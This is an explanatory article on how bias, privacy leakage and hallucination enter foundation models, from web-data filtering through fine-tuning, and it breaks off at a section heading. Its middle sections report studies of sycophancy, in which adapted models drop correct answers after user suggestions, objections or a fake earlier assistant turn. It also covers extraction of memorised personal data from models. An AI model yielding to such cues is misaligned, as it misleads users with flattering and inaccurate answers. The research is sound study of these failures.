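# Where bias, privacy leakage and hallucination arise in foundation models, from pretraining data to deployment

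## Foundation models, their training stages and three kinds of failure

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on a broad collection of data and then adapt to many uses. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in 2021, partly because "language model" had become too narrow. Similar methods now produce systems that write prose, describe photographs, draw pictures or generate video. Such models reached the public in 2022 with the releases of ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

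These models share some persistent faults, namely bias (treating or depicting groups of people differently), privacy leakage (sometimes disclosing personal information) and hallucination (presenting false statements as fact). All three can occur without a malicious user. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on models used as their developers intended and groups its concerns under reliability and responsibility. A reliable model does its job accurately, consistently and robustly, especially when conditions differ from those of training. A responsible model behaves in line with ethical principles and social values, which include fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Hallucination is mostly a failure of reliability, and bias and leakage are mostly failures of responsibility, though a system that misreads one dialect more often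 than another arguably fails at both.

Yang and colleagues also observe that such issues "emerge at different stages" of a model's construction. They divide the causes of hallucination among data, training and use, but organize their chapters by kind of problem rather than by stage. They cover literature only up to May 2025, so they miss the past year and a half of work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) organize *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* by stage, from data preparation to commercial use, and devote much of it to deliberate attacks. They say that toxic text and private details enter with the data and that the model then absorbs them during pretraining.

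### From web pages to a finished product

Most companies keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 language models, which makes them a convenient worked example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which together contained 252.6 billion documents.

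Filtering removed most of that. The team dropped spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and every page that a language detector did not label as English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and deleting copies and near-copies reduced the total to 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored the remaining documents for quality, and the team repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times in the final mixture. A separate collection of academic PDFs went through a filter for personal information, which removed 4.9% of the documents that reached it. The filter was based on whether a document of that type is meant for the public, so a conference paper with its authors' names and employers stays and a bank statement is removed. The result was about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), roughly three quarters of them from web pages.

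Pretraining turns those tokens into a base model. The method for text is next-token prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, to make the token that did come next more probable. In symbols, training minimizes

−Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where tᵢ is the i-th token of a document. The formula has a term for what the text contained and no term for whether it was true.

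Two other training objectives matter for images. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns by contrastive matching. Given a batch of images and captions, training moves the numerical representation of each image closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions. Image generators mostly use diffusion. Engineers add random noise to training images, and the model learns to remove it. To generate a new image, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt.

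Most of the effort goes into pretraining. For the larger Olmo 3 model, it took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished version, on up to 1,024 processors. Those 47 days include a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, which Ettinger and colleagues weighted toward mathematics, code and question-answering. They also mixed in instructions and worked reasoning, so the line between pretraining and adaptation is not sharp. A base model continues text and has had little training in responding to users. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, base models reproduce the patterns of their data indiscriminately, including misinformation and toxicity.

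Olmo 3 handles only text. To build a model that also handles images, developers usually connect a vision encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, to a language model through a small network called a projector. *V-GIFT* (2026), a study of how to train such models, describes the common method. Developers first train only the projector, using image-caption pairs. They then train the projector and the language model, and sometimes the encoder, on triplets of image, instruction and desired response. The resulting model can answer questions about a picture.

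That last step is an example of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example inputs paired with the outputs its developers want. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before it answers, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.25 million such examples, with responses largely written by other language models. Fine-tuning turns a base model into one that follows instructions. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a programming model from the Chinese Qwen series, much of the underlying knowledge comes from the earlier stages, and fine-tuning reshapes it into instruction-following behavior.

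Preference and reward training comes next. In its classic form, people compare several responses to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A shorter method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The preferences don't always come from people. For each of 200,000 prompts, the Olmo 3 team treated a strong model's response as the better one and a much weaker model's response as the worse. They then used reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts, where the reward came either from an automatic check, such as running the code or comparing the answer with a known solution, or from another model acting as judge. After this stage, the model is ready for release as an assistant or a specialist.

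Developers then compress many models. One method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. Seven billion weights take about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, too much for a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, but only about 3.5 gigabytes at four bits, which fits. Another method, distillation, trains a small model to imitate a large one. Both methods start with a finished model and produce a smaller one that behaves almost the same, but the remaining differences can matter a good deal for bias, leakage and hallucination.

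In deployment, the model becomes part of a product. Along with the user's request, it receives the developer's standing instructions, retrieved documents, stored memories of earlier conversations and the results of software tools. These inputs can include private information that was not in any training set. Filters may check the model's output before the user sees it.

### What the three failures are and how researchers measure them

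Bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or depicts groups of people. Yang and colleagues give an example from machine translation. The English phrase "the engineer" does not specify gender, but its German translation must, and translation systems tend to choose the masculine "der Ingenieur". In one English-German corpus, the masculine form was 75 times as common as the feminine. An image generator would show the same bias if it nearly always produced a man when asked for "an engineer at work".

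Most measures of bias compare two groups. Give the model f prompts about group A and prompts about group B, score each response with some function S, and the model counts as fair on that score if the averages agree:

E[S(f(X_A))] = E[S(f(X_B))].

S might be a classifier's rating of how respectfully a text describes a person, applied to completions of "This woman works as" and "This man works as". Other tests use the model's probabilities rather than its generated text, and check whether it assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a nearly identical one without the stereotype. Yang and colleagues stress that their definition is only one of those possible. One flaw is that a model passes if it insults both groups equally.

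Privacy leakage occurs when a model, or the system around it, discloses personal information to someone who should not receive it. In the best-known early case involving text, researchers extracted phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by giving it suitable opening words and letting it continue. Image generators also leak personal information. Yang and colleagues cite work that recovered more than a thousand training images from diffusion models, including photographs of individual people.

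Researchers also use extraction of this kind to measure memorization, by counting how many training examples they can get a model to reproduce. The count is a lower bound, because the weights may hold examples that the method didn't extract. The other standard test, membership inference, tries only to determine whether a given record was in the training data. It works poorly on large language models. Wang and colleagues report that it barely beats guessing in most settings. One reason, according to Yang and colleagues, is that the training set is so large that many texts outside it closely resemble texts in it. Neither test detects leaks that involve no memorization, as when a model reads a home address from a photograph that a user has uploaded, or when a chatbot's replies in a long conversation reveal what it has inferred about someone.

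Hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Yang and colleagues separate conflicts with the world (factuality) from conflicts with the material in front of the model (faithfulness), and the difference is real. A model that has instructions to summarize one passage of an article and summarizes another has hallucinated in the faithfulness sense, even if every sentence of the summary is true. They also offer a formal version, in which a response y is a hallucination if

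p_v(y | x_input, x_external, f) < ε.

Here v is a checker that compares the response with the input and outside knowledge, and ε is a threshold the evaluator picks. The verdict therefore depends on the checker and its sources as well as on the model. Evaluators of long texts often split an answer into individual claims, look up evidence for each, and report the share that the evidence supports.

The classic failure with images is object hallucination, in which a model mentions things that are not there. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) shows a caption that lists a bottle, a beverage and a condiment, none of which are in the photograph. CHAIR, an older measure, is the share of objects mentioned in a caption that are not in the image. Li and colleagues found that CHAIR scores changed with the wording of the prompt. LLaVA, an early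 open image-reading model, scored 10.5% when asked for "a short caption" and 18.8% when asked for "a brief description".

Their replacement, POPE, consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The original test used 500 images with six questions each. Exactly half the questions named an object in the image, and the other half named an absent one. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways. Random sampling picks any missing object, popular sampling picks missing objects that are common across the image collection, and adversarial sampling picks missing objects that usually appear with what the image shows, such as a refrigerator in a kitchen without one. The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the model's "yes" answers are right) and recall (how many of the objects present get a "yes").

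F1 can be misleading because a program that answers "yes" to every question has a precision of one half and a recall of one, which gives an F1 of 66.7. LLaVA answered "yes" to 99% of the adversarial questions and scored 67.0, so its score reflected almost no ability to notice that something was missing. Li and colleagues therefore also report the rate of "yes" answers.

POPE proved steadier than CHAIR when they reworded the question, but its scores depend on how the model's answers are read. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, tested a later version, LLaVA-1.5, compressed to four bits, and read its answers in two ways. The model's vocabulary has separate entries for "yes", "Yes" and the same words with a space in front. A common-sense shortcut is to compare the scores of plain "yes" and plain "no", but the model did not produce either entry once in 9,000 questions.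 The same model's adversarial F1 was 76.1 with this shortcut and 82.2 when read from the entries it did produce. Five of the six papers that Jayakumar and Thilak checked reported improvements on this test smaller than that gap, and none of the six stated how it read the answers. Those improvements may still be genuine, since each paper may have used one method throughout, but comparisons of POPE scores across papers deserve little trust.

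### Origin, amplification and exposure

A cook puts too much salt in a stock. As the stock simmers, water boils off and it becomes even saltier, although nobody has added more salt. A guest tastes the excess salt at dinner. The fault originated when the cook added the salt, simmering amplified it, and the guest noticed it at the table. Someone who knew only about the dinner might wrongly blame the way the soup was served.

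The same three roles apply to models. In the translation example, the origin is plausibly the text collection, which has 75 masculine engineers for every feminine one. A later stage that favors the most typical answer could amplify this strong tendency into a consistent choice of the masculine form. A user's request for the translation then exposes the fault. One stage can play more than one role, and a stage can expose a fault it did not create. The distinction also matters for repair. The cook can use less salt next time or thin the soup at the table, and these fixes differ in effort and effectiveness.

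The common measures detect failures in a finished model without identifying the stage that caused them. When a model claims to see a refrigerator that is not in the image, a POPE score does not identify whether the vision encoder lost visual detail, the language model relied on which objects usually appear in kitchens, or the fine-tuning examples taught the error. Li and colleagues found that, in the models they examined, around half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common in the image collection behind most of the fine-tuning data. This hints that the fine-tuning data plays a role, but objects common in that collection are also common in kitchens and in writing about kitchens, so the correlation is consistent with more than one cause. Separating the causes requires changing one stage, holding the others fixed and checking whether the hallucination disappears.

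## How a failure is traced to a training stage

Tests of a finished model can't identify the stage that caused a failure, because every stage adjusts the same weights, which carry no record of which stage produced which behavior. An assistant that drops a correct answer as soon as a user says "I think the answer is B" may have learned this from web pages, from fine-tuning examples or from raters who preferred agreement, as the section on preference training explains. For this reason, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that a model is a snapshot of a process, and that researchers have to study the process to learn why a behavior emerges.

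### What four designs can prove

The cheapest approach is to count things in the training data and check whether the counts predict the model's behavior. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, did this for social stereotypes. They compared the probabilities that models give to paired sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair they computed how much more often "Italy" and "lazy" occur together in the training text than chance would predict,

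PMI(u, v) = log [ p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v)) ],

and subtracted the same quantity for "Italy" and "diligent". In two models with a billion parameters each, this difference had no correlation with the model's preferences before training. From step 2,000 onward the correlation was positive and statistically clear, even after the researchers allowed for word frequency and sentence length.

The timing makes it plausible that the model learned the stereotypes from those word patterns, but a correlation can't show what would happen if the text were different. Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Leaving out Reddit moved the gender scores closer to neutral on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. So knowing where an association is common doesn't reliably predict what deleting a source will do. The next section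 describes a regression on the image collection LAION-400M that also relies on counts.

Comparing a base model with its adapted version shows when a behavior changes. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) used this comparison to study cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from logical or consistent choice and need not involve groups of people. One is the certainty effect, a preference for a sure prize over a risky one that is worth more on average. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the strongest human-like bias), the base GPT-3 model scored 0.00 and two later tuned versions scored 0.24 and 0.67. Mistral, an open model, went from 0.03 to 0.29 after tuning. The study left open whether tuning created the bias or strengthened a tendency from pretraining.

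The comparison also assumes that the base model can produce usable answers to the test. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) describes a base model with 27 billion parameters that gave usable responses to only 19 of 120 items. A score near zero can mean that the model lacks the bias or that it didn't follow the question. Testing the versions between base and final narrows down when the failure appeared, but the result still depends on the test. For Olmo 3 7B, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that agreement with users more than doubled during preference training, while Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found increases of only two to four percentage points on three other tests.

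Researchers can test by experiment whether a behavior comes from fine-tuning or from the base model, by training each of two base models on each of two fine-tuning sets. If the behavior appears in both models with one set but not the other, that set is responsible. If it appears in only one of the models, whichever set is used, something in that base model is responsible. The experiment usually can't show that the cause is pretraining data, because base models tend to differ in architecture and size as well.

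The remaining design replaces one component of a model and leaves the rest alone. In models that read images, the component can be the vision encoder, as the section on connecting images to a language model describes. In a language model it can be a single internal state. Yahia and colleagues added noise to the word that names the group ("Italy"), which disrupted the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence, and then restored one internal state from an undisturbed run. They measured the recovery as

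(P_restored − P_noisy) / (P_clean − P_noisy),

where P is the average difference in log-probability between the stereotyped sentence and its opposite. A value of 1 means that the one state brought back the whole preference. They then inserted states from the base model into the adapted model, and the other way round. In all three model families the recovery was about the same as with the model's own states, so adaptation had left the internal representation of the stereotype largely intact. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) fits with this. It reports that bias scores in base models and their instruction-tuned versions correlate above 0.98, although tuning reduced the bias somewhat. Replacing a component shows what it does in the model, but it can't identify the documents that shaped it.

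### Two base models and two instruction sets

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) answered the question that *Instructed to Bias* had left open. They swapped the instruction data of two models, a method they call cross-tuning. They chose OLMo-7B, an early Olmo model, and Google's T5-11B because both are open and their tuned versions had clearly different biases. Tuned OLMo scored −0.13 on the certainty effect and −0.32 on belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Tuned T5 scored 0.17 and 0.50. OLMo's instruction data was Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and an assistant, and T5's was Flan, which combines more than a thousand language tasks in a question-and-answer format.

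The researchers fine-tuned each base model on each set with three random seeds, which gave 12 models. The seed determines random details of training, such as the order of the examples. They tested all 12 models on 32 cognitive biases, 30 of which came from a benchmark of 30,000 cases about management decisions. In one version of the anchoring test, for example, the model must decide what share of a company's testing equipment to allocate to some purpose. In the other version, it must first say whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The model gets a positive score if its answers are higher after it sees the irrelevant 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1.

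Some biases varied widely with the random seed used in training. On status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 with the three seeds, while its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. A single training run could therefore have given a bias score of either sign. Averaging over the seeds helped, and the averages correlated moderately with the scores of the original tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

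To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and checked whether the points form tighter groups when sorted by base model or by instruction data. One of their measures is the silhouette score. If a point lies at average distance a from its own group and b from the other group, its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

so 1 means perfect separation and 0 means that the groups overlap completely. They repeated the analysis with 6,000 scores per model, one for each scenario, and again with six models that other teams had made from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. Those six had gone through full fine-tuning on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations.

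| Grouping | OLMo and T5, 32 bias scores | OLMo and T5, 6,000 scenario scores | Llama 2 and Mistral, scenario scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By k-means, an algorithm that ignores the labels | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping the models by base model separated them better than grouping them by instruction data in every comparison. When k-means split the scenario scores into two clusters without labels, the clusters matched the two base models with only two exceptions. However, even the separation scores for grouping by base model were close to 0, so the groups overlap considerably, and instruction data also had a statistically significant effect on the scenario scores of the OLMo and T5 models. The choice of base model therefore mattered more than the choice between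 these instruction sets, but this doesn't mean that instruction data is unimportant.

### Cues that change a correct answer

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied seven cues that pull a model toward a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question:

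- The user suggests the wrong answer.
- The prompt contains an irrelevant argument for it.
- The prompt contains a true but irrelevant fact that points to it.
- The worked examples before the question have wrong answers.
- The worked examples share a surface feature that happens to go with the wrong answer.
- The worked examples follow a misleading pattern based on hindsight.
- The conversation contains a fake earlier turn in which the assistant has already chosen the wrong answer.

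The researchers tested the base and adapted versions of five model families, asking each question with and without its cue. They counted a flip when the model was right without the cue but chose the cue's answer with it. They counted the cue as resisted when the model was right both times.

| Model family | Flips, base | Flips, adapted | Base flips relative to adapted | Flip rate, base | Flip rate, adapted |
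|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,953 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,222 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,626 | 1.7% | 6.6% | 50% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 280 | 7,146 | 3.9% | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,677 | 152% | 54% | 24% |

In four families, the base model had only 0.2% to 3.9% as many flips as its adapted version. Gupta and colleagues emphasize these ratios, but the ratios exaggerate the contrast because they compare raw counts. A model can flip only if its first answer is correct, and base models gave fewer correct answers. The last two columns instead divide the flips by all cases that either flipped or resisted. By that measure, the adapted versions of Mistral and Olmo 2 still flipped about eight times as often as the base models. Missing cases may also affect the comparison. With the irrelevant argument, base Olmo 2 produced no usable cases,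 while the adapted version flipped on 866 of 1,108. Gupta and colleagues explain that base models rarely gave a readable answer letter after such an argument.

Qwen is the exception, since its base model flipped more than its adapted version. Its developers had used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. Base Qwen may therefore have learned to behave like an assistant before its official adaptation, though Gupta and colleagues could not test this. They did have the intermediate versions of Olmo 2, where most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, when the flip rate among questions the model could answer correctly rose from 5.3% to 57.7%.

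They also looked for the tendency inside the models. At each layer, a network represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists over the flipped cases, subtracted the average over the resisted cases and scaled the result to length 1:

d = (μ_flipped − μ_resisted) / ‖μ_flipped − μ_resisted‖.

This direction runs from resisting the cue to following it, and a new case that lies further along it is more likely to flip. In pairs of one flipped and one resisted case, drawn from questions not used to compute the direction, the flipped case lay further along it 69% to 82% of the time on average, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

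The researchers also intervened on the direction by subtracting a multiple of d from an adapted model's internal state while it answered. This corrected between 7% (Llama) and 20% (Qwen) of the flipped answers, and at least 90% of the answers that had resisted the cue stayed correct. Subtracting a random direction of the same strength corrected fewer than 5%. The direction therefore affects the answers, but at least four fifths of the errors remained after it was subtracted. At five times the strength, the subtraction corrected 29% of Llama's flipped answers but made too many previously correct answers wrong.

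Most base models flipped too rarely for the researchers to compute a direction from those flips. Instead, they took the questions on which the adapted model had flipped or resisted and checked whether the base model's internal state already separated the two groups. Since the flipped questions might simply be harder, they repeated the check without the cue and subtracted the result. In the four families other than Qwen, the remaining separation was small, between 0.01 and 0.09 on a measure where perfect separation scores 0.5 above guessing. The exception was the user's explicit suggestion, at 0.17, while five other cues averaged 0.03.

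### Why both results can hold

The swap experiment compared fine-tuned models with one another, and the cue experiment compared models before and after adaptation. A behavior can take its form from the base model but appear only after fine-tuning. Different fine-tuning may then change how strong the behavior is, but not its form.

Itzhak and colleagues draw the same distinction between latent bias, which they suppose pretraining creates, and observed bias, which appears in the answers. Their results are consistent with it. Before tuning, OLMo scored 0.00 on the certainty effect and 0.04 and 0.00 on two measures of belief bias, and clear biases appeared only afterwards. But they inferred the latent bias from tuned models rather than measuring it directly. For most of the cues that Gupta and colleagues tested, pretraining seems to have left almost no latent bias.

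The behaviors differ too. Human writing is full of anchoring and of preferences for a sure thing, so a base model has plenty of chances to absorb them. A fake earlier turn by an assistant probably has few counterparts outside chat data. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found such a split within sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. They measured how far a model prefers its own answer to the one the user suggests (its lead) and how much of that lead the suggestion removes (the push). The answer can change to the suggested one only if

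push ≥ lead.

Adaptation made the typical lead of a model's original answer about two to twenty times larger, so an adapted model can change its answer less often than its base model even when a suggestion affects both equally. Base models were already affected more by a professor's claim than by a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons between suggestions, the same suggestion had the stronger effect on both the base model and its released descendant. But when the user only objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, and every adapted model gave way more often than its base. Models therefore seem to learn to defer to claims in the prompt during pretraining and to give way to objections during adaptation.

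The two studies still conflict on how readily base models yield to an answer the user suggests. Yao and colleagues' base models generally switched more often than the adapted versions, whereas Gupta and colleagues' base Llama yielded in only 2 of 412 cases, even though both teams used the same Llama model. Yao and colleagues' prompts ended with "Answer:", which a base model can easily complete, so the format may explain part of the difference, but neither study establishes whether it does.

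*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) shows that the stage to which a failure is traced can also depend on how finely the behavior is measured. The study gave 30 model lineages short moral stories, supplied a first verdict on the model's behalf, and had the user disagree. In most lineages, the average willingness to yield was present before adaptation. For six released models, the study also tried to predict which stories each model yielded on from its earlier versions, after accounting for how each version behaved without pressure. Using the version that had just finished preference training removed 85% to 98% of the remaining prediction error, while using the base model removed at most 15%. So the profile across 32 cognitive biases mostly follows the base model, while the particular questions on which a model gives in to a user mostly follow its adaptation.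 The claim that bias comes from pretraining is therefore too broad to be useful unless the behavior and the measure are specified.

### Limits of the evidence

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. The cross-tuned models had at most 11 billion parameters and Gupta and colleagues' had at most 9 billion, probably far fewer than the models behind leading commercial assistants. Yao and colleagues repeated part of their work with models of up to 72 billion parameters, and adaptation still made leads larger. The tests of cues also required models to answer without reasoning first. In a small trial where the models did reason, Gupta and colleagues found a much weaker direction that had little in common with the original one. Their results may therefore not carry over to current systems, many of which reason at length.

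The swap experiment has a weakness that may favor its conclusion. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added numbers, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The resulting models recovered at least 85% of the gain in general knowledge that full fine-tuning had produced, but not all of the biases. Fully tuned T5 had scored 0.50 on belief bias, 0.86 on status-quo bias and 0.90 on favoritism toward one's own group. The LoRA versions averaged 0.10, 0.19 and 0.19. If the method weakens the effect of fine-tuning, the base model will look more important than it is. This is less of a concern for the Llama 2 and Mistral models, which had gone through full fine-tuning, but there were only six of them and nobody had controlled how they were made.

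The hardest problem is that a "base model" may now have been trained on instruction data. Huang and Cai tracked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through midtraining, when its training data began to include instructions. At the end of the first pretraining stage, the model was 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict after a user disagreed than after a neutral remark. Two thousand steps into midtraining, this difference was 59 points. A researcher who started from the released base model would attribute the increase to pretraining, although it occurred when the instruction data was introduced. Adapted models also helped select and write the pretraining text for Qwen 2.5.

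## Collecting and filtering web data

Before pretraining, developers select a small part of the web, and their choices affect what the base model can learn. CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images with captions, is a well-documented example. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (*DataComp*, 2023) built it for a competition that fixes the training method and lets entrants choose the training data.

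### From a web page to a training pair

Suppose a job seeker uploads a picture of her résumé to a slide-sharing site in 2016. The page's code contains the image's address and its alt-text, a short description that screen readers speak for blind users. Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied most of Olmo 3's training data, copies the page.

Gadre and colleagues searched the archive's snapshots from 2014 to November 2022 and extracted the address of every image that had alt-text, which they used as the caption. About 88 billion pairs of address and caption remained after they removed duplicates. They tried to download roughly 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion.

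The team then applied two safety filters. A language classifier scored each caption for obscenity, threats, insults and similar content, and the team dropped every pair that scored above 0.1 on any of these. Another classifier detected sexually explicit images. The résumé would pass both filters because neither screens for personal information. Together, the filters removed about 19% of the pairs and left 13.6 billion.

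The team also removed images that nearly matched those in the finished models' tests, so that a model wouldn't get credit for recognizing a picture it had already seen. That left 13.1 billion pairs, from which the team drew 12.8 billion at random. This deduplication did not look for copies within the pool, so if an image-hosting site had copied the résumé, both copies could stay.

Finally, a face detector marked the position of each face it found. CommonPool is a table of image addresses, captions and extra data such as these positions, so each user has to download the pictures again. The download script blurs the marked faces unless the user switches blurring off. If the detector found the job seeker's face in her portrait, the script blurs it, but her name, address and phone number stay legible.

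### Personal documents and missed faces

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, checked what this process lets through. In April 2025 they downloaded the smallest version of CommonPool, a random 0.1% sample, with the default settings. They used software to read any text in the images, then checked that text and the captions with a personal information detector and keyword searches. The detector often flagged random digits as account numbers, so the researchers inspected the flagged items by hand and counted only those they could confirm.

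Researchers found credit cards with names and security codes, driver's licenses, Social Security numbers, passports and birth certificates in CommonPool, some of them children's. They traced one Social Security number, in a military document, to a post by a social media account in the name of the person it belonged to. CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so deleting the post would not have removed the number from the dataset.

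The search for résumés and cover letters returned 3,634 images that could still be downloaded. Of these, 805 were legible and not obviously fake. The researchers then looked for each person online and accepted a match only if a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar page shared at least three details with the document. They confirmed 168 documents this way, which implies between 136,000 and 200,000 such images in the full dataset, with 95% confidence. The true number is probably higher, because the count leaves out people without a public profile and résumés that the keywords missed. Of the 168 documents, 112 gave a physical address. Some résumés in the sample also disclosed a disability or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

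To test the blurring, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's commercial face detector on 100,000 of the images. In 1,445 of them, it reported a face where CommonPool's detector had found none. Manual inspection confirmed real faces in 854 of these, and the rest were drawings or false alarms. At that rate, the full dataset contains 100 to 119 million images with real faces that the blurring tool missed entirely. Most of these faces are small and may be hard to recognize, but others are sharp, and 52 of the 854 images came with a name. The estimate excludes images where both detectors failed or where CommonPool's detector found only some of the faces.

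Blurring also leaves other identifying data in place. About 102,000 images in the small version had location tags in their files, and in a sample of 5,000 of these, 28.6% gave precise coordinates. None of this establishes that a model will reproduce an address or a card number, because that depends on what the model memorizes. The section on how pretraining stores personal data covers memorization.

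### Why opt-outs and robots.txt did little

Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool, works with a tool that lets people search the dataset and remove their information. To use it, people must know that the dataset exists, suspect that they are in it and find every copy of their information. People also had to search for their own information in LAION-5B, an earlier collection of about five billion pairs that developers used to train Stable Diffusion. When someone found their own medical records there and asked to have them removed, one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since the dataset contained only links.

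Website owners can also use a robots.txt file to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. Common Crawl follows these files, but CommonPool's snapshots end in 2022, and many sites began to restrict AI crawlers only in 2023. The script that downloads the images ignores robots.txt and follows only a different tag, which a site must attach to each image separately.

When Hong and colleagues ran the script, 21.4% of the links failed, and 19% of those failures were refusals of access. So about 4% of all links led to sites that now blocked the script. Blocking it doesn't remove the copies that earlier users had made, and the captions of the blocked images are still in the table. Also, robots.txt reflects the wishes of a site's owner, who may never have asked the people in the pictures.

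### Which groups appear with which words

Bias depends on how often groups and words appear together across a dataset, whereas a single image can violate someone's privacy. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) counts how often they appear together in a collection of 400 million image-text pairs from Common Crawl, 376 million of which the researchers still had. An object detector drew 277 million boxes around people. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size, leaving 200 million. A person who checked 200 images found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. In 10%, a box surrounded something other than a person, and in 7.5%, a person had no box.

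To label perceived gender, three image-reading models each labeled a sample of three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team kept 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, mostly unanimously, and trained a faster classifier on them to label all 200 million. This classifier matched the agreed labels in 97.2% of test cases. A classifier for perceived race or ethnicity, built in much the same way, reached 87.4%.

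Two people then labeled 648 images independently. Their race and ethnicity labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.638 with the classifier's and 0.654 with each other's, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The classifier therefore agreed with a human labeler about as well as a second human did, but neither method can determine how the people pictured would describe themselves.

Men occupied 42% of the boxes and women 35%. To find which groups appear with crime, the researchers took all captions that contained any of 63 words related to crime and computed for each group

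Δ = (share of images with crime words) / (share of all images) − 1.

Δ was +57% for men, +206% for people who look Middle Eastern (about three times their normal share), and +51% for people who look Black. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often than expected. Captions of men were more often negative in tone than captions of women (33% against 21%, leaving out neutral ones), and captions of Middle Eastern people were the most negative of any ethnic group (40%). These counts do not distinguish a suspect from a victim, a judge or an actor, and a model that learns from co-occurrence receives no label for that distinction either.

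Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether such counts predict the behavior of trained models. They used more than 2,000 words for people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner". For each word, they took the images that had the word in their captions and showed only women or only men, and computed the share that showed women. For CLIP, they measured how much closer the word's representation was to pictures of women than to pictures of men. For Stable Diffusion, they generated 100 pictures per word and counted the women.

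A straight line through these points explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender bias, depending on the pictures used for the test, and 63% to 64% in two versions of Stable Diffusion. The researchers summarize this as 60% to 70%. The statistic is

R² = 1 − Σ(bᵢ − b̂ᵢ)² / Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²,

where bᵢ is the model's bias on word i, b̂ᵢ is the line's prediction and b̄ is the average.

The 60% to 70% figure is an R², which measures how well the data predicts which words will be more biased than others. It doesn't show what share of the bias comes from the data or how much training amplifies it. Suppose women appear in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the training images for four occupations, and in 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% of the images the model generates. A straight line fits these points almost exactly, so R² is about 1, yet the model has exaggerated every imbalance.

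The unexplained 30% to 40% could have several causes. The count covers only direct co-occurrence, but a word may also become associated with a gender through other words that often appear next to it. The training method may also matter, but testing this requires training CLIP from scratch. Curved fits raised R² by only one to three points. The Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, so the result for them also assumes that the two collections are similar. The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

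### How a quality filter changes the mix

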